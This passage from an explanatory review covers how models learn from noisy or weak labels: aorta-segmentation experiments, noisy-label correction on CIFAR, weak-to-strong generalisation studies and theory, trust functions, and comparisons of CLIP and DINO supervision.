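In *Taurus*, Hu and Sharma (2026) found a much larger difference on medical scans. In their system, an automated program outlines the aorta, the body's main artery, in CT scans, and a language model reviews and edits the outlines. They hid the human outlines from the system, trained new models on either the human outlines or the system's, and tested these models against human outlines of other scans. The score measures overlap, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match.

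On a collection of aneurysm scans, models trained on human outlines scored 0.975, while models trained on the system's outlines scored 0.699 and did worse on all 40 test scans. On a second collection, the scores were 0.804 and 0.522. The system's errors in the second collection were systematic. In 13 of the 78 training scans, it got the patient's orientation wrong.

Some of the difference in the second collection may come from the format of the labels. When Hu and Sharma gave the system the human outlines as a starting point, models trained on its output still scored 0.723, compared with 0.804 for models trained on the original human outlines. In the aneurysm collection, the same procedure did not lower the score. Models trained on human outlines also have an advantage because the test outlines follow the same conventions, even where those conventions are debatable or the outlines are wrong.

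The labeller in this experiment was also rather poor. The training outlines came from the earliest version of the system. Later versions drew much better outlines, but nobody has yet used them for training. The experiment therefore shows how much harm gross, repeated errors can do, but it is weaker evidence about machine labels in general.

### What reduces the learning of errors

If labellers' errors depend only on the true category, developers can estimate how often labellers mistake one category for another and adjust the training loss to compensate, as Natarajan and colleagues proposed for two classes. On the version of CIFAR-10N with 40% wrong labels, a method of this kind raised accuracy only from 77.7% to 79.8%.

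Methods that try to identify the wrong labels did far better. Networks usually fit correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so examples with a high loss early in training are more likely to be mislabelled. One method, DivideMix, discards the suspicious labels and treats their images as unlabelled data. It reached 92.6% on the same labels, compared with 95.4% on the original ones, and Wei and colleagues found that it did almost as well with human errors as with artificial ones. Most of the workers' mistakes were therefore recoverable, probably because the correct label was still the most common one among similar images. If most labels for some kind of image were wrong, the correct labels would have the high loss, and a method like this would tend to discard them.

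Self-supervised pretraining protects against labelling errors in a different way. In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) used contrastive learning to pretrain networks on the training images without their labels, then trained them briefly on the labels. The "random" errors in this table are spread evenly over all the wrong categories.

| Labels | CIFAR-10 without pretraining | CIFAR-10 with pretraining | CIFAR-100 without pretraining | CIFAR-100 with pretraining |
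|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 88.6% | 56.2% | 59.4% |
| 40% random errors | 73.0% | 82.8% | 41.4% | 50.4% |
| About 40% human errors | 72.7% | 78.7% | 43.9% | 47.6% |

Pretraining helped in every case, and it helped more as the number of random errors grew. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, it raised accuracy from 27.3% to 57.2%. Szczecina and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes networks more robust to both random and human errors.

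The table supports this for random errors but hardly at all for human ones. Pretraining improved CIFAR-10 accuracy by 5.4 points even with the original labels, because it produced a better network. With random errors the gain was 9.8 points, so more than four points of that gain appear to come from protection against the errors. With human errors the gain was 6.0 points, barely more than with the original labels, and CIFAR-100 shows the same pattern. The networks in the human-error tests had half as much pretraining, but in other tests in the study most of the benefit had appeared by that point.

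This makes sense if pretraining works by teaching the network which images resemble each other. Random errors are scattered among similar images, so the correct labels on the other images outweigh them. But if people mislabel a whole group of similar images in the same way, recognising that the images are similar doesn't help, and could make the error easier to learn.

Correcting errors of that kind requires information from outside the original labels. Akasukpe and colleagues used their analysts' answers to train a classifier that receives the three models' judgements along with the text of the passage and the regulation. It matched the analysts on 82.4% of the disputed pairs, compared with 73.7% for the best single model. Most of the improvement came from including the text, which suggests that each model's reliability depends on what the passage is about. But the classifier needed thousands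 of human labels, all for pairs on which the models disagreed. Nobody checked the 11,161 pairs on which all three models agreed, so any mistake they shared is still in the dataset.

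## How much of a weaker labeller's error does a stronger model inherit?

When every labeller makes the same mistake, the correction has to come from elsewhere, possibly from the model being trained. A large pretrained model may be able to answer correctly a question that a small model labels wrongly. Training on the small model's labels might bring out that ability, or it might teach the large model to repeat the small one's mistakes. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when the student ends up more accurate than its weaker teacher.

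### The 2023 experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. A small model took the place of the person. The team fine-tuned it on correct labels and had it label a fresh set of examples, then fine-tuned a large model on those pseudo-labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

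PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A PGR of 0 means the student is only as good as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. A negative PGR means it is worse than its teacher. In one of the team's smaller tests, the image classifier AlexNet labelled ImageNet pictures for DINO, a network pretrained without any labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the test images, the student on 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels on 74.9%. The student therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of about 0.42.

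The main tests used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to pretrain as the smallest. Results varied greatly by task. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is right, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, which asked for the best first move, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were similar in size. On the third task, predicting which of several chatbot responses people had preferred, as a reward model does, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

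Burns and colleagues improved on these figures with simple changes, though none worked on every task. For chess they used a chain of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one. For the language questions they added a term to the loss that rewards the student for agreeing with itself:

loss = (1 − α) × (log loss against the teacher's label) + α × (log loss against the student's own answer)

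Suppose the student's answer is "yes" and the teacher's label is "no". If both are held fixed, the loss is lowest when the student gives "yes" a probability of α, so the student keeps its own answer when α is above one half. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt small students, as would be expected if their own answers were less often right.

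Later models have long overtaken GPT-4, the strongest model in these experiments, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest. The findings about which of the teacher's mistakes the students copied are more lasting.

### Which mistakes the students copied

On every task, students trained in the ordinary way agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of the teachers' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the student had seen every example once. On the language questions, stopping at the peak would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR. Nobody could do this in practice, because finding the peak requires correct labels.

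But larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to learn them. This looks like evidence against Yudkowsky's view that a better learner will find the labeller's errors sooner. Burns and colleagues suspected that the result depended on how hard the teacher's errors were to predict, and tested this with artificial teachers.

One experiment used the internal features that a mid-sized model computed for a set of science questions. The teacher was a linear classifier that could use only some of those features, and the student was the same kind of classifier with access to all of them, so it could reproduce the teacher exactly. Trained on the teacher's labels, the student ended up hardly more accurate than the teacher. When it was trained instead on correct labels that had been flipped at random to give the same error rate, it became much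 more accurate than its labels. A further version added random flips to the labels of a teacher that the student could reproduce. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the teacher had before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

In another test, the team made the teacher's labels as easy as possible to copy by adding a sentence to every question saying that the writer thought the answer was correct, or incorrect, according to the teacher's label. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the extra loss term. Large language models can easily learn a teacher's errors if the input reveals them, so the earlier finding about size probably reflects how hard it is for a large model to predict a small model's particular mistakes.

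A stronger model that copies its labeller's mistakes may still become better at representing the right answer. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on weak labels, then used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the models' internal activations. The classifier's accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 72% for a linear classifier on models without the weak fine-tuning and 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. This fits the idea that training on labels partly selects from what a model already learned in pretraining, but the team needed correct labels to extract the answers.

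### When a student must beat its teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, under certain conditions, a model trained only to match some labels must be more accurate than those labels. Their theorem concerns numerical predictions under squared loss. Here *f* is the correct rule, *w* is the teacher's rule, *s* is the student's rule, and d(a, b) is the average squared difference between rules a and b over all inputs. Training chooses *s* as the rule closest to *w* among those the student can learn.

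The theorem assumes that the student can learn the correct rule, and that the set of rules it can learn is convex, so a weighted average of any two rules in the set is also in the set. This holds, for instance, when developers freeze a pretrained network and train only a final linear layer. Then

d(s, f) ≤ d(w, f) − d(s, w)

The last term, the misfit, measures how badly the student fits its training labels. If the teacher's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3.

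The proof takes a few lines. Splitting w − f into (w − s) + (s − f) and squaring gives

d(w, f) = d(w, s) + d(s, f) + 2 E[(w − s)(s − f)]

The theorem follows if the last term is not negative. Moving the student's rule a small step from *s* towards *f* gives a weighted average of the two, so the student can still learn the new rule. If the last term were negative, a small enough step would bring the rule closer to *w*, which is impossible because *s* is already the closest rule the student can learn.

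In other words, when the student could have learned the correct rule, any part of the teacher's labels that it fails to fit is error, so failing to fit it makes the student more accurate than the teacher. If the student can match its teacher perfectly, there is no misfit, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain. This happened with the science questions, where the student had all of the teacher's features. In this theory, a "strong" student is therefore one whose features suit the task, not necessarily the one with the most capacity. Charikar and colleagues found that when training data are scarce, the less expressive of two models can be the stronger in this sense.

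The misfit is an attractive measure because calculating it doesn't require correct labels. But a student may also fit its labels badly because it can't learn the correct rule. Charikar and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for this case, with extra error terms that shrink to zero as the student's best possible rule approaches the correct one and the number of pseudo-labels grows. If the student's best rule is far from the correct one, those terms can be larger than the gain.

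### The part of the error that a student can represent

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, replace the inequality with an exact formula that still holds when the student can't learn the correct rule. Their simplest student predicts with a weighted sum of fixed features, and training finds the sum closest to the teacher's labels. Any rule then splits into a part that the student can represent and a remainder. The product of the two parts averages to zero, so their mean squares add up to the mean square of the whole rule, as in Pythagoras' theorem.

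Write the teacher's labels as *f* + *e*, where *e* is the teacher's error. Training gives the student the representable part of *f* plus the representable part of *e*. The student is therefore wrong in two ways, since it has picked up some of the teacher's error and it also lacks the part of *f* that it can't represent:

student's risk = A + (mean square of the representable part of e)

Risk here means average squared error. *A* is the mean square of the part of *f* that the student can't represent, which is the risk it would have after training on correct labels. The teacher's risk is the mean square of *e*. The student has lower risk than the teacher exactly when the mean square of the part of *e* that the student can't represent is larger than *A*.

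In Li and Cai's example, *A* is 2 and the teachers' risk is 5 in both cases. In the first case, the representable part of the error is 1, so the student's risk is 2 + 1 = 3. In the second, the representable part is 4, so the student's risk is 2 + 4 = 6. A student can therefore be better or worse than its teacher, even when the teachers are equally accurate. (Li and Cai state these figures as averages over two teachers in each case, but the sums are the same for a single teacher.) If we know only that the teacher's risk is 5, the student's could be anything from 2 to 7.

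We can test the formula on the labeller who got every stamped image wrong. A student whose features don't register the stamp can't represent that pattern, so it would fail to learn most of the error. A student with more detailed features that do register the stamp would learn it. More detailed features help a student learn the correct labels but can also lead it to copy the labeller's mistakes, and which effect is larger depends on what those mistakes are.

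The formula holds only for squared loss and for students that respond linearly to their labels, which excludes fully fine-tuned language models. Li and Cai's experiments all used synthetic data, and they leave open how often a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness in practice. In a specially constructed set of teachers, the rank correlation between accuracy and usefulness to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they were structured.

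### Why unlabelled data can't show which teacher is better

Li and Cai prove that a developer cannot always choose between two teachers by training a student on each and comparing the results on unlabelled inputs, however much data there is. In their example, each input has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. Teacher 1 predicts 2u + z + v, and teacher 2 predicts −2u + z − v. Training drops the *v* term, so their students predict 2u + z and −2u + z.

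Suppose the correct rule is either ½u + v or its negative. The mean square of a weighted sum of these features is the sum of the squared coefficients, which gives the following risks.

| Correct rule | Teacher 1 | Student of teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Student of teacher 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 |

Both rows have the same inputs, teachers' predictions and students' predictions. They differ only in which rule is correct, and this reverses which student is better. No procedure without access to correct answers can distinguish the rows, however many more students it trains on mixtures of the two teachers' labels.

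The example also shows that the misfit can fail to predict a student's gain over its teacher when the student can't represent the truth. Both students have a misfit of 1, because each drops a single *v* from its labels, but in each row, one is worse than its teacher by 1 and the other is better by 3.

Little information is missing, though. Here, one correct answer without noise would show which rule is right, since the two rules never agree. In general, the best way to weight several teachers depends on fewer unknown quantities than there are teachers (at most two for three teachers, for example), however many features the student has. Li and Cai show that these quantities can be estimated from a few correct labels, and that the expected extra risk from estimating them imperfectly shrinks in proportion to the number of labels. Estimating them is much easier than learning the correct rule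 from the same labels.

### Too many pseudo-labels

These formulas assume that the student has enough pseudo-labels to fit its teacher as closely as its features allow. A shortage of pseudo-labels can itself filter out error. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a linear teacher and a linear student with the same features and the same training method, so neither is stronger in the usual sense. If there are fewer pseudo-labels than features, many rules fit the pseudo-labels perfectly, and the training method produces the one with the smallest weights. The student then learns its teacher's rule along some directions in the data and nothing along the others.

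The student can beat its teacher if the directions it learns contain more of the truth and less of the noise in the teacher's training labels. With too few pseudo-labels it misses too much of the truth, and with too many it also picks up the noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate the range of pseudo-label counts for which the student does better, which depends on the noise and on how unevenly the data vary in different directions. In some cases the range splits into two, and in others the student does better with any number of pseudo-labels below the number of features. If the student has more features than its teacher, extra pseudo-labels can become helpful again, because the number of features then limits how much error passes to the student.

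This result is about linear models, but it resembles the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw during training. Zeinalpour and Najafi also point to Busbridge and colleagues' (2025) distillation experiments on language models, in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. Collecting more labels from the same weak source can therefore make a student worse.

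### Weak labels on unfamiliar data

In the 2023 experiments, the teacher labelled data of the kind it had trained on. People supervising very capable models would often have to judge unfamiliar cases, like a radiologist reading scans from a new type of machine. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues repeated the AlexNet and DINO experiment with a teacher trained only on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The teacher then labelled ImageNet-C, which contains the same kinds of picture with corruptions such as blur. On 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the student was less accurate than its teacher.

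In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study a more specific kind of shift. They use datasets such as Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. A minority of pictures, 5% in the original training set, have the opposite background. They examine what happens when the share of these pictures differs between the teacher's training data and the data the teacher labels for the student.

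In their linear theory, the student always beats its teacher if the two shares are equal and there are enough pseudo-labels. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, so a gap of 30 percentage points reduces it nine times as much as a gap of 10. The gain can disappear even with unlimited pseudo-labels. This happens because the teacher's rule is most reliable for the average background in its own training data, much as a straight line fitted to a scatter of points is most reliable near the middle of the points. A student that ignores the background learns roughly the teacher's rule for the average background in the *student's* data, where the teacher may be less reliable.

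Balancing a dataset usually protects a model from relying on backgrounds, but balancing only the student's data can reduce its gain over the teacher. When Liu and colleagues used a teacher trained on unbalanced pictures, the student's average gain over that teacher was positive on all four of their image datasets if the student's data were just as unbalanced. The gain fell as they made the student's data more balanced. With a teacher trained on balanced data, balancing the student's data helped. A developer who can't change the teacher may therefore do better to match the student's data to the teacher's than to balance the student's data alone.

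### Learning how much to trust each teacher

Jeon and colleagues' remedy is to use several teachers and learn how much weight to give each one. Training alternates between adjusting the student to fit the weighted average of the teachers' labels and adjusting the weights to bring that average closer to the student's predictions. The weights could settle on whichever teacher happens to resemble the untrained student, so training begins with equal weights and only the examples on which all the teachers agree.

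Jeon and colleagues tried this on three image collections with natural shifts. The iWildCam pictures come from wildlife cameras in new locations, the Camelyon17 tissue slides come from a new hospital, and the FMoW satellite images come from a later period. The table gives accuracy.

| Dataset | Teacher | Student of one teacher | Three teachers, equal weights | Three teachers, learned weights | Student trained on correct labels |
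|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 43.8% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9% | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| FMoW | 26.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

The average PGR was 1.8% with a single teacher, 10.4% with three equally weighted teachers and 16.1% with learned weights. Most of the improvement came from using three teachers instead of one. Even with learned weights, the student fell far short of one trained on correct labels. The method did much better at judging sentiment in Amazon reviews by new reviewers, where it raised the PGR for one pair of language models from 30% to 86%.

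In most runs, the most accurate teacher received the largest weight, although the method used no correct labels. This doesn't contradict Li and Cai, who proved only that no method can do this in every case. The method starts from the examples on which the teachers agree, which assumes that agreement is a sign of correctness. But the three teachers differed only in the random numbers used to train them, so they may well have agreed on some mistakes.

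### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues need neither extra teachers nor labels showing which pictures belong to the minority. After the usual training, they keep the examples on which the student is most confident and train it again on the teacher's labels for those examples, using a different loss:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label, and *q* is a number between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches 0, the new loss becomes the ordinary log loss, which is 4.6 when the student gives the label a probability of 1%. With *q* = 1, the loss for the same label is 0.99. The new loss thus penalises the student less for giving the teacher's label a very low probability, which helps if the label is wrong.

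The second round of training raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, data mix and pair of models. The mean improvement ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across datasets. These percentages are relative to the first student's accuracy, so they can't be compared with the PGR figures above. Accuracy also improved on the group of pictures where it was lowest, by 21% on Waterbirds.

When the teacher had trained on unbalanced pictures and the student's data were balanced, part of the benefit came from discarding minority pictures. The examples the student was confident about included fewer of them, which made the student's data more like the teacher's. The method also depends on the student's confidence being a fair guide to which labels are right, because a student that had confidently learned its teacher's mistakes would keep them.

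### Trust functions

The methods above assess a label by comparing it with other predictions. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) instead trains a small network to use the teacher's internal state at the end of its answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. This network, called a neural trust function, learns from a dataset whose correct answers are known. It then scores the teacher's answers on a different dataset, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

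For general knowledge, the trust function learned from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and scored the teacher's answers on five other multiple-choice question sets. About 98% of the labels it kept were correct. The table shows the average accuracy of some of the students.

| Teacher (accuracy) | Student | Before training | Trained on randomly chosen pseudo-labels | Trained on trusted pseudo-labels | Trained on correct labels |
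|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B (43.1%) | OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-1B (43.1%) | OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

In five of eight pairs of models, the students trained on trusted labels were statistically indistinguishable from those trained on correct labels, and in one pair they were significantly better. Uzunoğlu and colleagues call this near-lossless and report recovery figures mostly above 90%. These figures measure progress from the untrained student, unlike the PGR, which measures it from the teacher.

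OLMo2-13B was already far more accurate than its teacher before any training. In the PGR formula, its untrained score of 73.8% covers 81% of the distance between the teacher and the ceiling, and training on random pseudo-labels raises this only to 83%. By the other measure, random pseudo-labels recovered 12% of the possible improvement over the untrained score, and trusted ones recovered 96%. A high PGR can thus mean that the student was already accurate without the teacher's labels, and some of the high figures in older experiments may partly reflect this. Burns and colleagues found that their largest models could do many of the language tasks when prompted with five correctly labelled examples.

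Choosing labels made less difference in mathematics. A small Qwen3 model that solved only 4.3% of problems from AIME, a hard competition for school students, wrote solutions to other problems for Qwen3-8B to learn from. Even with a random selection of these solutions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME rose from 18.9% to 26.0%, compared with 26.6% with the trusted ones and 27.4% with correct answers.

The trust function is itself a model trained on correct labels for a related task. It worked when the new questions had the same format as the old ones, but became less reliable when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. The method therefore still needs good labels, but for a task where people can more easily supply them. Using it on questions that nobody can check requires assuming that the signs of a correct answer inside the teacher are the same as on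 questions that people can check.

### Unreliable demonstrations and comparisons

All of these students learned from answers or from preferences, but language models usually learn from example responses first and then from comparisons. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) examines what happens when both are unreliable. The flawed examples and comparisons came from small language models and from people working under time pressure.

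Fine-tuning on the flawed demonstrations still improved the model. Training it afterwards on the flawed comparisons did not improve it further, at least with direct preference optimisation, a common method that raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair.

Ye and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to repair the demonstrations. They split the demonstrations into halves, trained a model on each half, and had each model write new responses to the requests in the other half. The unreliable labeller compared each new response with the original demonstration, and they kept the one it rated higher. They then fine-tuned the model afresh on the revised dataset and repeated the process. This method, called iterative label refinement, beat preference optimisation on mathematics, coding and following instructions safely.

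A plausible explanation is that mistaken comparisons affect the two methods differently. In label refinement, a mistaken comparison adds one worse response to a large dataset, and fine-tuning can average out scattered mistakes of that kind. Preference optimisation pushes the model directly towards whatever the labeller rates highly, even when the rating is wrong. Refinement should give less protection if the labeller consistently prefers a certain kind of bad response, because each round would add more responses of that kind.

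### How far model teachers resemble human ones

Nearly all of these experiments use a small model as the weak labeller, although the real concern is human labellers. Burns and colleagues identified two ways this could make the results too optimistic. One is that a large language model learns in pretraining to predict what people write, but gets no comparable practice at predicting a small model's outputs. It may therefore copy human mistakes much more easily, and the human simulator described earlier is the extreme case. In the test where the question revealed the teacher's label, almost all of the gain disappeared, which suggests how bad this could be.

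The other concern is that the students' pretraining data probably included good human answers to similar questions. In that case, fine-tuning only had to bring out something those answers already demonstrated. A model supervised on tasks beyond human ability would have no such examples. The experiment with DINO partly addresses this concern, because that network was pretrained without any image labels and still recovered between 42% and 58% of the gap. But recognising objects in photographs is well within human ability, and the pictures themselves contain most of what a network needs to group them.

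The reward-modelling task treated people's recorded preferences as the correct labels. A student that recovered the whole gap would therefore have matched those preferences, including any that were mistaken. The experiment could show whether a large model avoids repeating a small model's errors, but not whether it avoids repeating human errors.

Human and model labellers both make mistakes that depend on the input. The workers who relabelled CIFAR-10 mislabelled particular kinds of image, and small language models tend to fail on particular kinds of question. This makes weak models a better substitute for people than random flips are. The ensembles are less convincing, because teachers that differ only in their random starting points probably vary less than people with different training and experience do, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge.

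Burns and colleagues proposed a direct check in which children of about eight or nine would label data for a strong model. If Li and Cai's formula applies here, the result would depend on what the model can represent. A model pretrained on human writing has features for many human misconceptions, so it could inherit more error from a child than from an equally accurate small model.

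## Does the kind of supervision matter when the inputs are the same?

Labels differ in form as well as accuracy. A photograph of a duck can come with the category "drake", the title its photographer gave it, or the votes of 50 people who looked at it. In self-supervision, it may come only with an altered copy of itself. A network might learn something different from each of these, even if none contains a mistake.

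Comparing finished models rarely shows whether the kind of supervision matters, because developers who change the labels usually change the images too. For example, OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from 400 million web images and their captions, whereas a standard ImageNet classifier learns from about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one category. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. To classify a new picture, CLIP chooses the closest of several phrases, such as "a photo of a dog".

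CLIP learned from language and handled unfamiliar pictures much better than earlier models did. But it also had more images, more varied images and a different loss, so language may not have been the reason. An experiment has to keep the images the same to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the images.

### Effective robustness

Such an experiment also needs a fair measure of robustness. Models that score higher on ImageNet usually score higher on related test sets as well, so a better score on unfamiliar pictures may only mean that the model is better in general. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, therefore measured effective robustness, which Rohan Taori and colleagues had introduced in 2020. It is a model's accuracy under distribution shift beyond what its ordinary accuracy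 predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β, a curve fitted to the accuracies of many standard models, predicts acc₂ from acc₁.

For example, ImageNetV2 is a later attempt to reproduce ImageNet's test set, and most ImageNet models score about 12 percentage points lower on it. Suppose that standard models that score 75% on ImageNet score 63% on ImageNetV2. A new model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 points. If standard models that score 80% on ImageNet score 68% on ImageNetV2, a new model with those same two scores has an effective robustness of zero, even though its ImageNetV2 score is also above 63%.

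OpenAI's CLIP models lose only about 6 points of accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. The number of training images can't explain this by itself, because earlier work found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy without changing its effective robustness.

### The same photographs with captions and with categories

To test whether the captions explain it, Fang and colleagues needed photographs with both captions and categories. Many ImageNet pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and an older release of ImageNet listed their web addresses. The team used these addresses to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images, and called the resulting dataset ImageNet-Captions. One picture in the category "payphone", for instance, is titled "A Phone Call at Night". The category name appears somewhere in the text for 94% of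 the images.

The team trained a small CLIP model on the images and their text, and trained the same image network on the images and their categories. When both used all the images, the model trained on categories was much more accurate on ImageNet, at 48.7% against 31.5%. The fairest comparison for the CLIP model is therefore with models that learned from categories for only part of the dataset and reached a similar accuracy.

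| Test images | Categories, 30% of the images | Categories, 40% of the images | Captions, all the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 29.3% | 33.8% | 31.5% |
| ImageNetV2 | 23.1% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 10.8% | 13.0% | 10.9% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 3.6% | 4.7% | 2.7% |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 6.0% | 7.9% | 9.1% |

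A straight line between the two category models' results predicts 25.3% on ImageNetV2 for a model that gets 31.5% on ImageNet. The caption model got 24.0%, so by this rough calculation its effective robustness is −1.3 points. Its effective robustness is also slightly negative on the renditions and sketches, but about +2.2 points on ObjectNet. The caption model therefore doesn't show the large and consistent advantage of OpenAI's CLIP.

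Two variations make it less likely that the small caption model simply trained badly. In one, the team replaced each caption with a phrase such as "a photo of a payphone", which contains no more information than the category. A model trained with CLIP's method on these phrases reached 50.5% on ImageNet, slightly more than ordinary classification, but it was no more robust, scoring 17.4% on ImageNet-R compared with 21.5% for the classifier. In the other, the team started from the text network of OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. This raised accuracy on ImageNet to as much as 38.3%, again without adding effective robustness.

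Fang and colleagues then tried the reverse, keeping a varied set of images and removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, which contains about 15 million Flickr photographs with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on it have higher effective robustness than ImageNet models. The team pretrained a network on the photographs by contrastive learning, without the text. For fine-tuning, a program searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories, so a photograph with "church" in its caption was labelled "church". Only 11% of the photographs received labels. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the captions.

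The self-supervised stage doesn't explain the robustness either, because several contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet images. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution. Captions contribute indirectly by letting developers train on varied web images without paying anyone to sort them into categories.

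The conclusion doesn't identify which property of the images matters. ImageNet-Captions and YFCC-15M both consist of Flickr photographs, so the difference probably comes from how people selected them. ImageNet's category-by-category searches may have favoured typical examples. The classifier in the YFCC test also depended on human language, because its labels came from words the photographers had written.

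### CLIP and DINO on equal terms

Fang and colleagues used models that were small by later standards. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, repeated the comparison with 10 million web images, training CLIP on the images with captions and DINO on the images alone. Both models had the same architecture and went through the images 20 times. But their losses differed, because DINO learns by matching altered copies of the same picture. The experiment therefore compares two whole training methods and doesn't isolate the effect of the captions.

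The team tested each network by linear probing, which means freezing the network and training only a linear classifier on its output to predict the test collection's categories.

| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (new images in the style of CIFAR-10) | 82.8% | 86.0% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
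| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |

The two models lost almost the same amount of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, which agrees with the earlier result. Captions made a large difference to recognising car models and bird species. Liu and colleagues attribute this to language helping a network distinguish categories that look alike, though the flowers don't fit that explanation. Perhaps people who post pictures of cars often name the model in the caption.

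The robustness result is weaker than it looks, because linear probing may hide CLIP's known robustness advantage. When Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's own CLIP this way, it lost 10.6 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, as did the official DINO model. Earlier work found that fine-tuning a model reduces its effective robustness, and training a classifier on ImageNet's categories could have a similar effect. Both test sets are also quite close to the originals.

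Liu and colleagues also connected each network to a language model and asked the combined model questions about pictures. The two networks did about equally well on most kinds of question, but CLIP scored 47.5% against 40.0% when the answer depended on reading text in the image.

That advantage seems to depend on the scale of training and the choice of images. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and a newer version of DINO on the same 2 billion web images, using networks with up to 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). CLIP's average score on 16 sets of questions about images stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters, while DINO's kept rising and overtook it at 5 billion.

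At 2 billion parameters, CLIP was still ahead of DINO, with an average of 53.0% against 50.8%. On questions about text and charts, it led by 36.1% to 26.8%. Fan and colleagues then trained DINO only on the 1.3% of the images that showed charts, tables or documents, repeating them to keep the total amount of training the same. Its score on text and charts rose to 40.4% and its average to 53.7%, both higher than CLIP's. Changing the images improved reading more than adding captions did, even though captions seem like they should help most with reading.

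Language still influenced the DINO models in several ways. A vision-language model picked out the images with charts and documents, and the collection's builders had originally selected images by matching their captions to a list of concepts. The question-answering tests also involved further training on written questions and answers. Each method kept its own training recipe, and the team didn't test robustness to distribution shift. The study therefore supports the idea that the images matter for general ability, but it can't confirm the finding about effective robustness.

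### Does self-supervision make models more robust?

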